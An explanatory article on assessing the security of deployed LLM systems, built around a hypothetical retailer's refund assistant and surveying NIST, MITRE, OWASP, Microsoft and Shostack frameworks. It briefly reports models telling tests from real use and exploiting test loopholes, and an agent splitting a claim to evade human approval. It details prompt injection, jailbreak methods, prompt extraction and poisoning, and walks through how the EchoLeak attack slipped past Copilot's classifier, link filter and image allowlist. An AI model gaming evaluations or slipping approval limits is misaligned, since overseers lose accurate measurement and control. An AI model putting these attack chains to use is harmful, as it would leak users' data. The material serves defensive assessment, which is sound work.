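# Security risk assessment for deployed large language model systems and the effect of perceived capability

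## What is assessed, and by whom

A security risk assessment of a large language model system is an attempt to work out what could go wrong with the system, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Few organisations train their own. Most pay a developer for access to a model and build something around it, such as a search tool for staff or an assistant that answers customers.

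The assessment covers the whole deployed system. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) treat the system as including the model's prompts, its safety policies, the document stores and memory it draws on, the tools it can call, the monitoring, and the people who operate it. They define it this broadly because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent (an LLM system that takes actions through tools) with permission to change a database.

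### The refund assistant

A hypothetical online retailer of household goods has built an assistant on a rented model. The assistant reads incoming email, looks up customer records, drafts replies, and issues refunds of up to $200 without human approval. Larger refunds go to a member of staff. All figures in this example are invented.

The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported a European Commission survey, published in October, in which 42% of small and mid-sized firms used AI or automated management software. Customer service was the most common use, at 47% of those firms. Only 2% fully automate decisions, so a system that pays out money without human supervision is more autonomous than most.

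### How an email becomes a payment

When an email arrives, the retailer's software assembles one long stretch of text, the model's context. It begins with the retailer's standing instructions: what the assistant is for, the refund policy, which tools exist. Then comes the email, then whatever the software found in the customer's record. The model's own software cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

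P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. To issue a refund for a retailer, the model writes a short text in an agreed format, naming the refund tool, the order and the amount. Ordinary code recognises the format and makes the payment. The model only produces text, and whether that text leads to a payment depends on what the retailer has connected to the model.

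The model processes the retailer's instructions and the customer's words as one sequence of tokens, with nothing to keep them apart, and either can change its prediction. So if a customer complains about a late parcel and adds a sentence that looks like an instruction to the assistant, the model may act on it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from what its deployer intended. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, as it does here.

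SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has been solved. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the values separately, so that the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. A December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to favour the deployer's instructions, or mark the email as data. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that there will never be a complete fix. The argument depends on how current models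 work, so a different design could overturn it, but a company deploying a system today has to plan without a complete fix.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that somebody without them can trick into acting on their behalf. The remedy is then mostly ordinary code outside the model that limits what the system can do. The post repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would take the refund tool away from the assistant, since strangers who email the shop may not issue refunds. The retailer wants the convenience, so it keeps the tool and caps refunds at $200. A risk assessment is meant to determine whether that trade is sensible.

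### The vocabulary of risk

Security specialists use the words "vulnerability", "threat" and "attack" more strictly than most people do. A vulnerability, as Natanzi and Tang define it, is a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or that can cause trouble by accident. A threat is a harmful event that the weakness makes possible, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to cause such an event. For the refund assistant, the mixing of instructions and data is a vulnerability, and a payment to someone not entitled to it is a threat. An email written to obtain that payment is an attack, but the loss can also happen without one. The assistant might misread the returns policy and pay an honest customer who had made a mistake.

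Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its impact. Natanzi and Tang add exposure as a separate factor, which matters because an assistant that reads mail from anybody on the internet gives an attacker far more chances than one that reads only mail from staff. A control is any measure that prevents, detects, corrects or compensates for the event. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the residual risk of prompt injection, it may not be a suitable use of an LLM.

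An example shows how the terms combine and where they mislead. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 emails a month, ten of them are attempts at a fraudulent refund, and one attempt in five succeeds. If the retailer loses $200 each time, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × $200, or $400 a month. Adding a filter that cuts the success rate to one in twenty reduces the expected loss to $100 a month, which most retailers would accept.

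But that sum holds only if the number of attempts stays at ten. Anyone who discovers that one email in twenty pays $200 has good reason to send 500, which would raise the expected loss to $5,000 (500 × 0.05 × $200). Unlike the likelihood of a flood, the likelihood of an attack depends partly on the choices of an opponent who reacts to the defences. A daily ceiling on total refunds, written in ordinary code, would limit the loss however many emails came in and however the model responded to them.

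The assistant can also read customer records, and the $200 limit does not stop it from pasting one person's address into a reply to another. Such a leak could easily cost the retailer more than a year of bad refunds, and the retailer has much less evidence for estimating how likely it is. Security specialists traditionally sort what they protect under confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay correct) and availability (the service stays up). Natanzi and Tang extend this list for LLM systems. Their most important addition for the retailer is agency control, which means that the system should not be able to exceed what its user intended, what its tools permit or what the organisation's policy allows.

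### Who does the assessing

Several kinds of organisation carry out assessments, and their results are not interchangeable, because each is trying to settle a different decision.

A model's developer tests it before release to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year on how they plan to manage such risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability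 could go unnoticed.

None of this covers the retailer's mailbox. The developer does not know that the retailer has connected the model to a payment system, what the refund policy says, or who reads the logs. The retailer, as the deploying company, knows these things or can find out. It decides whether to switch the assistant on, with which permissions, and under what conditions to switch it off. It can also act on what it finds, for example by lowering the refund limit the same day.

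Outside testers and auditors are used when someone, such as a board, an insurer or a large customer, cannot rely on the builder's word alone. Testers attack the system under agreed rules, and auditors check it against stated criteria. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) quotes a large property firm that now requires new suppliers to hold a certificate involving an outside technical assessment, because the result is "not just self-reported". In the twelve months before the survey, only 13% of British businesses had run a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, and 18% had carried out a security vulnerability audit. Of the businesses with audits, 28% had used only their own staff. These figures cover computer systems in general, and the share of businesses that has tested or audited an LLM system is presumably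 smaller.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, concentrate on the most capable models and on dangers to the public. Their findings inform ministers, regulators and developers. The retailer can read what they publish, but no institute will assess how its system handles refunds.

### How many organisations use these systems, and how many check them

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees were using large language models in June 2026. Figures for AI of any kind are higher and vary. *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an ONS figure of 35% for British businesses of the same size, up from about 12% in late 2023. Statistics Finland reports that 55% of enterprises used AI in 2026 (*Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026).

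Reported AI adoption varies with the survey question as well as the country. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted American figures in which AI use appears to jump at firms of every size. In November 2025, the Census Bureau had broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, so the figures from before and after the change are not comparable. Anyone quoting a single adoption figure ought to state the question behind it.

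The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 64% of respondents' organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% includes the 24% that reviewed their tools only once, as well as the 40% that did so periodically. About a third had no process.

Some of the rise from 37% to 64% probably reflects real and rapid improvement, but the two surveys also had different respondents. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on only 321 people, while the later survey drew on 804 executives and specialists in 92 countries. Those 804 included 316 chief information security officers, whose job is to have such processes.

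The British government's survey, with fieldwork between August and December 2025, covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses, most of them small. DSIT and the Home Office found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices in place to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Part of the gap between this 24% and the Forum's 64% comes from the wording, since the British group includes firms that are only considering AI and have little to secure yet. Most of the rest probably comes from who answered. The British figure is the better guide to the ordinary firm, while the Forum's describes organisations with a security department. In either survey, a firm could truthfully answer yes if all it had done was send its supplier a questionnaire.

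Interviewers for the British survey also asked businesses how much they considered security when buying software of any kind. Only 22% said they considered it to a large extent. The largest group, 38%, chose the answer that it was not a major concern and that they purchase from established companies. Those buyers rely at least partly on the supplier's reputation in place of an assessment.

### Three views of where the risk lies

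People disagree about what an assessor should examine most closely in a system like the refund assistant. Some think risk depends mainly on what the system can reach, including the mail it reads, the records it opens, and the money it can send. Others think it depends mainly on what the model can do, because greater ability changes both the harm a model could cause and its chances of detecting a trick. Still others think a model's reputation distorts the estimate, leading assessors to judge the reputation without examining the system.

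A person can hold all of these views at once. The disagreement is about where to put limited effort, and it is hard to follow without distinguishing three things that are often all called "powerful".

Authority is what the system has permission to read, change, send or spend, as recorded in its configuration. Measured capability is what the model does in tests, such as the share of planted fraudulent emails it refuses to act on, and the measurement is only as good as the tests. Perceived capability is what an assessor, a user or the public believes the model can do, and this estimate can be too high or too low.

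Suppose the retailer replaces its model with a newly launched one that has had admiring press. The model's authority is still $200 a refund. Its measured capability at this job is unknown until the retailer reruns its tests, but its perceived capability jumped on launch day. If a manager now raises the limit to $2,000 because the new model seems so clever, the most that a single email can cost the retailer rises tenfold without anyone running a test. A more nervous manager might refuse the new model because of stories about its hacking skills, and leave the old one in place with access to every customer record the company holds.

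## How these systems fail and are attacked

The refund assistant can fail in about a dozen ways, most of which require an attacker. What an attacker can achieve depends first on what they control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes four kinds of control: sending queries to a model, changing documents that the system reads while it runs, changing the data from which the model learns, and changing the model itself. Anyone with an email address can send text to the refund assistant. Very few people could alter the underlying model, but anyone who did would affect every company that rents it.

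### Text that the model takes for instructions

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user. If the retailer also offered its assistant through a chat window on its website, a customer's message announcing a new, more generous refund policy might influence the model's prediction more than the real policy did. Vassilev and colleagues note that if the model can call tools, a user may also reach the systems behind it, for instance by having the model pass the user's commands to a database.

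A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from prompt injection. A customer who talks a retailer's assistant into a refund they aren't owed under its late-parcel policy has used prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the policy is not a safety rule. A customer who gets the assistant to explain how to make a bomb has jailbroken the model, and the main harm to the retailer is probably embarrassment.

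Some jailbreaks work because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. For example, a model may be able to interpret a request in a rare language or a simple cipher even though its safety training included few such requests. Other jailbreaks create a conflict between two trained habits, as when a role-play request brings following instructions into conflict with refusing. Attackers also automate the search for jailbreaks by having one model write attempts and another judge the replies. An attacker who has downloaded a model can also use its weights to calculate a string of text that makes it comply. Some of these strings work on other models, including models that the attacker can reach only as a paid service.

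The victim of an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a complaint about a late parcel, is often the system's legitimate user. An attacker can disrupt the service as well as obtain money or data. For example, if the assistant retrieves text stating that the refund tool is off limits, it could stop refunding honest customers. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a malicious email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack would spread like a computer worm.

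People may never see the injected text. An attacker can put it in a part of a document that isn't displayed, or use a short injection to send the model to a web page that holds a longer one. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), based on a year of attacks by the company's own testers, adds a variant for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The instructions may be in text too small for a person to read, or inside an image that the agent has to interpret.

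### Leaked data and leaked instructions

A deployed system can hold secrets in its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in its context, and in the data stores it searches. Natanzi and Tang stress that each place needs its own protection. For example, preventing a model from memorising names does not prevent a search tool from opening the wrong customer's file.

Models memorise some of their training text, especially rare or frequently repeated passages. An attacker who supplies the beginning of such a passage can sometimes get the model to complete it. This works better the more the attacker already knows, and larger models are more likely to reproduce text exactly. The rented model was probably never trained on the retailer's customer records. But if the retailer had it trained further on five years of support emails, fragments of those emails could appear in a reply to a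 stranger.

The context leaks more easily. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of hidden prompts from some models. The harm depends on what the prompt contains. Natanzi and Tang advise designers to treat the prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover, which means keeping passwords out of it. Even without a password, the retailer's prompt might reveal that refunds under $50 skip the fraud check.

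Leaks of this kind matter more in agents than in chatbots. Microsoft's testers found that many of their most damaging attacks depended on first learning which tools a system had or when it required human approval, and they could often learn this just by asking the system.

### Poisoned data and compromised parts

Poisoning means planting material that a system will later learn from or consult. Developers collect training data from huge numbers of websites, and some published datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain on such a list can replace its content. The poisoned data may create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears. A retailer cannot inspect its supplier's training data, and it could accidentally poison its own model by training it on unfiltered customer emails.

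Retrieval stores are easier to reach. If the assistant searches old complaints for precedents, a customer can write one designed to turn up in that search and steer the answer. Researchers have built attacks of this type that need only one planted document. If the assistant also keeps notes on each customer, an injected email could get it to record that a certain customer is always entitled to a refund. The assistant would then read that note in every later session, even after the email is gone. Microsoft describes a subtler version within a single session, in which material introduced at the start biases later steps although no individual step looks wrong.

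An attacker can also supply a bad component, such as a free model published with a backdoor in it. Researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive further training by the people who download the model, including safety training. Ordinary software packages carry the same risks here as in other software systems.

Attacks through tool connectors use an old route to deliver a new kind of payload. Many systems connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and each tool comes with a written description that the model reads. An attacker who changes the description can change what the agent does without adding any malicious code for a scanner to find. If the retailer used a connector to track parcels, an attacker could rewrite its description to tell the model to include the customer's full record in every lookup.

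Microsoft counted 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Microsoft also cites OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents that appeared in January 2026. An early audit of OpenClaw found 512 vulnerabilities, and the framework's plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of them credential stealers posing as trading bots.

### Output that nobody checks

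A model's output becomes dangerous when other software acts on it without checking. Suppose the retailer's staff read draft replies on an internal web page that displays whatever the model wrote. If an email gets the model to include web code in its draft, that code may run in an employee's browser. The remedy, which is decades old, is to treat the text as if a stranger had typed it and to strip or neutralise anything executable.

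Human approval can also fail. The retailer sends refunds above $200 to a member of staff, but Microsoft's testers got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They sometimes wore the approver down with requests, and sometimes split an action into steps that each looked too small to need review. In several engagements, text from outside led to serious results, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after somebody had started the agent. Microsoft recommends generating the approval message from the actual tool call, since an agent's own description of its next action may be misleading.

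Unchecked output can also be expensive, because developers usually charge by the token and a short email can request a task that loops or produces enormous amounts of text. Natanzi and Tang list these "denial-of-wallet" attacks alongside older attacks that flood a service until it stops. If a normal email costs the retailer two cents to process and a looping one costs $2, then 10,000 looping emails cost $20,000 instead of $200. Even without an attacker, the assistant and a customer's automatic out-of-office reply could answer each other all weekend unless ordinary code limits the number of replies.

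### Failures without an attacker

Excessive agency means functions, permissions or autonomy beyond what a system's task needs. It turns a model's ordinary mistakes into actions. For example, when a customer complains about one broken cup, a retailer's assistant might refund the whole dinner service because that is a plausible way to settle a complaint. It might also split a $600 claim into three $200 refunds, each within its limit, so that the staff who should have approved the payment never see it. This can happen if the retailer meant the limit to apply to each claim but wrote code that checks each payment.

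Next-token prediction does not check statements against the world, so a language model can state something false as fluently and confidently as something true. A retailer's assistant might tell a customer that a kettle has a three-year warranty when the warranty lasts one year. The retailer then has to honour the promise or dispute it with the customer.

According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the firmware of its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a critical flaw in how software components interacted, and attackers later stole more than $100 million in bitcoin. The case shows why a clean report from a model is weak evidence that code is safe. It does not show that AI review is worse than human review,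 since human reviewers miss such flaws too.

An agent that has permission to delete records only has to misread something to delete the wrong one. Asked to merge two records for the same customer, it might delete the one that holds the order history. If it makes such an error once in 10,000 tasks, the retailer, which handles 10,000 emails a month, should expect about one a month. How serious the loss is depends mostly on the retailer's backups.

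When several agents work in sequence, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and later agents can treat an earlier guess as fact. For example, a customer writes that a parcel may have been damaged in transit. The assistant summarises this as transit damage, a second agent files a claim against the courier, and a third marks the courier as unreliable. Even small error rates add up. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). Attackers can also exploit unchecked messages between agents. Microsoft describes a compromised agent that claims a role or permissions it does not have, and a coordinating agent that accepts the claim without verifying it.

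### Which flaws are old and which are new

As a rough test, a flaw is an ordinary software flaw if it would remain after the retailer replaced the model with conventional code. A staff page that runs whatever text it receives would still be unsafe, as would a refund tool with no daily limit, a malicious software package, a database without backups, or an agent that accepts another program's identity without proof. Engineers know how to fix these flaws, but language models make them easier to reach because far more people can influence a model's output than a conventional program's.

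Language model systems are subject to prompt injection, jailbreaks, memorised training data, backdoors in weights and confident falsehoods. These problems follow from how models work, and training and filters make them rarer but do not eliminate them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest designing applications on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious input will produce malicious output.

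Most real attacks need flaws of both kinds, which is one reason why people who try to classify them end up with different schemes.

### How NIST, MITRE and Microsoft divide the ground

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems first by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, corrupt its results, obtain private information, or enable misuse that the owner has tried to block. Within each goal, they sort attacks by what the attacker controls. Indirect prompt injection appears under several goals because the same technique, such as hiding instructions in an email, can serve more than one. This arrangement suits a retailer that wants to know what a stranger could achieve by email.

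The March 2025 edition of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) excludes failures that happen without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It has only a short section on agents, which describes research on their security as being at an early stage. NIST's website still listed this edition as the current one in November 2026.

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). ATLAS lists techniques by the stage of an attack, from reconnaissance through first access to the theft of data. This helps investigators reconstruct what an intruder did and helps defenders decide at which stage to interrupt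 an attack. Like NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS covers only failures that involve an attacker.

Microsoft's taxonomy covers only agents, but it includes both safety and security failures. The first version, from April 2025, rested largely on interviews and predictions about threats. The June 2026 version adds seven categories: compromised supply chains, hijacked goals, false claims of authority between agents, visual attacks, contaminated sessions, abuse of connectors, and disclosure of a system's capabilities. These categories overlap a good deal. For example, a poisoned connector description is both connector abuse and a supply-chain compromise, and it may well hijack the agent's goal, so anyone counting incidents by category would have to decide where to put it.

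Microsoft describes how often its testers exploited each weakness with phrases such as "very high frequency" and gives no figures. The testers also chose their own methods and targets. Their results are good evidence that these attacks work on deployed systems, but they don't reliably show how common each attack is among criminals. Microsoft's list is the best of the three for considering what could happen to the retailer, while NIST's is better for working out who could make it happen.

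### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on Copilot, named it EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's published account. The attacker had no login at the target organisation and could only send an email. For the attack to work, the victim only had to use Copilot for ordinary work.

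The attack on Copilot began with an email whose instructions were worded like a business request to its human recipient. The wording was innocuous enough to pass Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. The email also included a request that nobody mention it, so that Copilot would not name it as a source.

Later the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot's search brought the email into the same context as the company's internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot picked out sensitive details and wrote them into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but the attackers wrote the link in a different notation, which the filter did not detect.

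At this point the employee would still have had to click the link. To avoid that, the attackers had Copilot present the address as an image. Programs that display web content fetch images automatically, and the request would carry the secret to the attackers' server. Another safeguard allowed images to load only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the attackers routed theirs through it. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

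Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. The details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is fair in that the product and its defences were real, but the attack was a researchers' demonstration. The security nonprofit OWASP already ranked prompt injection as the top threat to LLM applications, and EchoLeak was a concrete example in a widely used product.

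Only the beginning of the attack chain depended on a language model. The gap in the link filter, the automatic image loading and the overly permissive Teams service were familiar web flaws, and fixing any one of them would have broken the chain or forced the attacker to rely on a click. Reddy and Gujral's more basic remedy is to keep outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's context. Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages in certain cases, but Copilot may then miss an email that the employee needs.

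### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its first findings on 3 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters article, gives the sequence of events.

In June, a developer on the team that maintains Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Someone familiar with the incident told Reuters that the malicious version had appeared in an advertisement above the real one in search results. Binance noticed afterwards, replaced the developer's computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company and met its supposed chief executive by video. The engineer then downloaded malicious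 code from the company.

On 20 October, the attacker used the job-seeking engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, the attacker used the second developer's computer and credentials stolen from the first to launch the theft. The attacker removed 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, and was still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first withdrawal, while Binance worked to stop the theft. Binance got about $2.85 billion of assets frozen and says it is repaying customers. It has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's (2026) *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*.

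Commentators blamed AI for the Binance theft before the details were public. The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. On the day Binance published its findings, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reported a remark by the exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, that AI was making hacking much easier.

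Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (13 November 2026) that the attack was new only in that the victim had AI. The rest was a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. In Segal's view, security experts have spent years discussing what hackers could do with AI models, and far less time on what hackers could do with companies' own AI tools.

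Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in how people understand the theft. Even so, Segal's argument fits the published steps better than Zhao's remark does. But it only covers what the attack required. The thieves could still have used AI to write the fake company's messages or prepare their code, and the sequence of events would look the same.

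It is also unclear how the attacker "hijacked" Binance's own tool. The attacker may have planted text for the tool to read, which would be indirect prompt injection, or may simply have operated the tool from the engineer's computer with the engineer's permissions. Neither Binance's findings, as Reuters reported them, nor Segal's comments establish which happened. If the attacker simply operated the tool, a model that resisted every injection would not have helped, and the flaw was in what Binance had allowed the tool to access.

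## The view that risk depends on what the system can reach

Binance's AI tool gave the thieves a route to the wallet developers' systems, whether they tricked the tool or operated it themselves. Some security specialists reason this way about every deployment. They assume that a language model will sometimes act on text it should ignore, whatever its makers do, and they judge a system by the damage that could follow.

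### Why these specialists plan for failure

David C treats the impact of prompt injection on a system with tools as the worst that could result from "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". For the refund assistant, the retailer would imagine a stranger using the refund tool with the customer database open. The retailer can work out most of the consequences from the system's configuration, without testing the model. A model's resistance to trickery is harder to establish because testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so they have to estimate it.

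A filter that blocks most attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts vendors who claim to catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

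Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content, so Willison advises removing one of them. The refund assistant has all three because it opens customer records, reads strangers' emails and sends replies. But the trifecta only describes data theft. The assistant can issue a fraudulent refund without using private data or sending a message, so a retailer that blocked replies would protect its customers' addresses but could still pay out fraudulent refunds.

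In June 2026, OpenAI released a setting of this kind for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. It limits outgoing network requests, although injected text can still distort the answers. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of notes, Willison welcomes the setting because it does not rely on a model to detect the attack. Willison also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

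In *PHANTOM-B*, the security consultant Adam Shostack (2026) makes a similar argument using the example of an employee who claims a luxury hotel bill and adds a story about how approving such expenses keeps staff loyal. If a model processes the claim and there are no other controls, the claim goes through. Shostack writes that the possibilities are "literally only bounded by what the LLM can do", which here means the actions the system lets it take.

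OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* extends the argument to accidental failures. Excessive agency allows damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so one limit can reduce the damage from several causes. A daily ceiling on refunds reduces the loss from a malicious email, a misread policy or a badly written prompt. This is probably the best argument for the view, because the retailer does not have to predict which failure will happen.

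OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises someone's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email could make the assistant search the mailbox for secrets and forward them. The developer could prevent this by using a plugin that only reads mail, by logging in with read-only access, or by making the user press "send".

The same reasoning suggests that the retailer's database, rather than the model, should restrict the assistant to the record of the customer whose email it is answering. No email could then extract another customer's address from the database, because that address would never enter the model's context. The retailer would first have to verify who is writing, for instance through a login, since anyone can forge a sender's email address.

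This approach has wide support. OWASP (2026) ranked excessive agency third in its latest list of risks to LLM applications. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, said the task was to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Natanzi and Tang judge that tool access and delegated authority are often stronger predictors of risk than model size, but they give no comparative data.

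Some newer evidence fits the view less well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that decides whether to allow each action so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation. Willison worries about a malicious software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions have the agent run a second package that steals data, and still wants to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

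### Drawing the refund assistant

Designers have to know what a system can reach before they can limit its reach. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes threat modelling as using a consistent method to anticipate problems. In Shostack's usual framework, the team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about those problems, and whether it did a good job.

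Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. The retailer's diagram shows the customer, the staff member who approves large refunds, and the model's developer outside the system. It shows the code that assembles the context, the refund tool, the customer records and the log inside the system. Arrows show what passes between them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes companies that train a model, operate someone else's, or call one over the internet. The retailer calls one over the internet, so one arrow shows customers' emails going to another company.

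Next the team marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that it trusts to different degrees. One boundary is where email arrives from the internet. A less obvious one is between the model and the refund tool. A stranger's email can influence the model's output, so that output deserves no more trust than the email. If the team puts the model and the payment code in one trusted zone, it will probably overlook the arrow between them, which is the most important one in the diagram. Shostack describes a student who called a model's diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, shortly after the class had discussed why they matter.

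For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six threats that is more than 25 years old. The team considers each threat for each part of the diagram:

- Spoofing: a stranger writes from a forged address to collect a customer's refund.
- Tampering: someone changes the refund policy that the assistant reads.
- Repudiation: a customer denies asking for a refund, and the retailer has no log to settle the dispute.
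- Information disclosure: a reply contains another customer's address.
- Denial of service: looping emails use up the month's token budget.
- Elevation of privilege: a person who may only send email gets the assistant to make a payment.

Prompt injection fits well under STRIDE's elevation of privilege category. But STRIDE would not lead a team to consider an assistant that invents a three-year warranty for a kettle, because nobody has forged, altered or stolen anything.

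### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 to cover such gaps. It lists eight prompts for the parts of a system that contain a language model, and teams still apply STRIDE to the whole system. The questions below apply PHANTOM-B to the retailer.

| Prompt | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Which outside text could lead to a refund? |
| Hallucination | What would an invented warranty cost? |
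| Anthropomorphization | Does anyone expect the assistant to avoid a bad refund out of guilt? |
| Non-explainability | Could staff explain why the assistant refused a claim? |
| Training issues | Could errors or planted text in the training data affect refunds? |
| Over-reliance | Do staff read the drafts before sending them? |
| Missing security engineering | Does the refund tool have a daily ceiling? |
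| Biases | Does the assistant refuse more claims written in poor English? |

Shostack intends these as prompts rather than categories, so a team that finds a threat doesn't have to argue about where it belongs. The list deliberately omits defences, because they change faster than the threats. It is written for companies that use a model rather than train one, so the prompt about training is mainly useful for choosing a model. Shostack cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

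Shostack warns against asking the model why it made a decision, because it will produce a plausible answer rather than an accurate account of its earlier processing. The retailer would instead need its own record of the email, the policy text and the tool call.

Anthropomorphization and over-reliance concern what people believe about the model and how they use it, so an assessment that starts from permissions still has to consider the staff. Shostack rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use and ATLAS as hard to learn and use, but reports no trial in which teams using PHANTOM-B found more flaws than teams without it.

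### Treating the model as an attacker

The security company NCC Group has a stricter method, which *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) calls Models-As-Threat-Actors. Designers should treat a model as a possible attacker, even if it is also an asset that an attacker wants to steal or a control that screens other data. They should deny it any asset they would not give to an attacker, especially if it reads untrusted data.

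For the retailer, this means replacing the model in the diagram with a hostile stranger and following every outgoing arrow. The stranger could open customer records, write to any customer in the shop's name and issue refunds. If the assistant keeps notes, the stranger could also plant a false note that affects later customers. nccdavid calls such shared material a "persistent world". The exercise assumes nothing about motives. Whether a model might act against its deployer without an outside attacker depends more on what the model can do.

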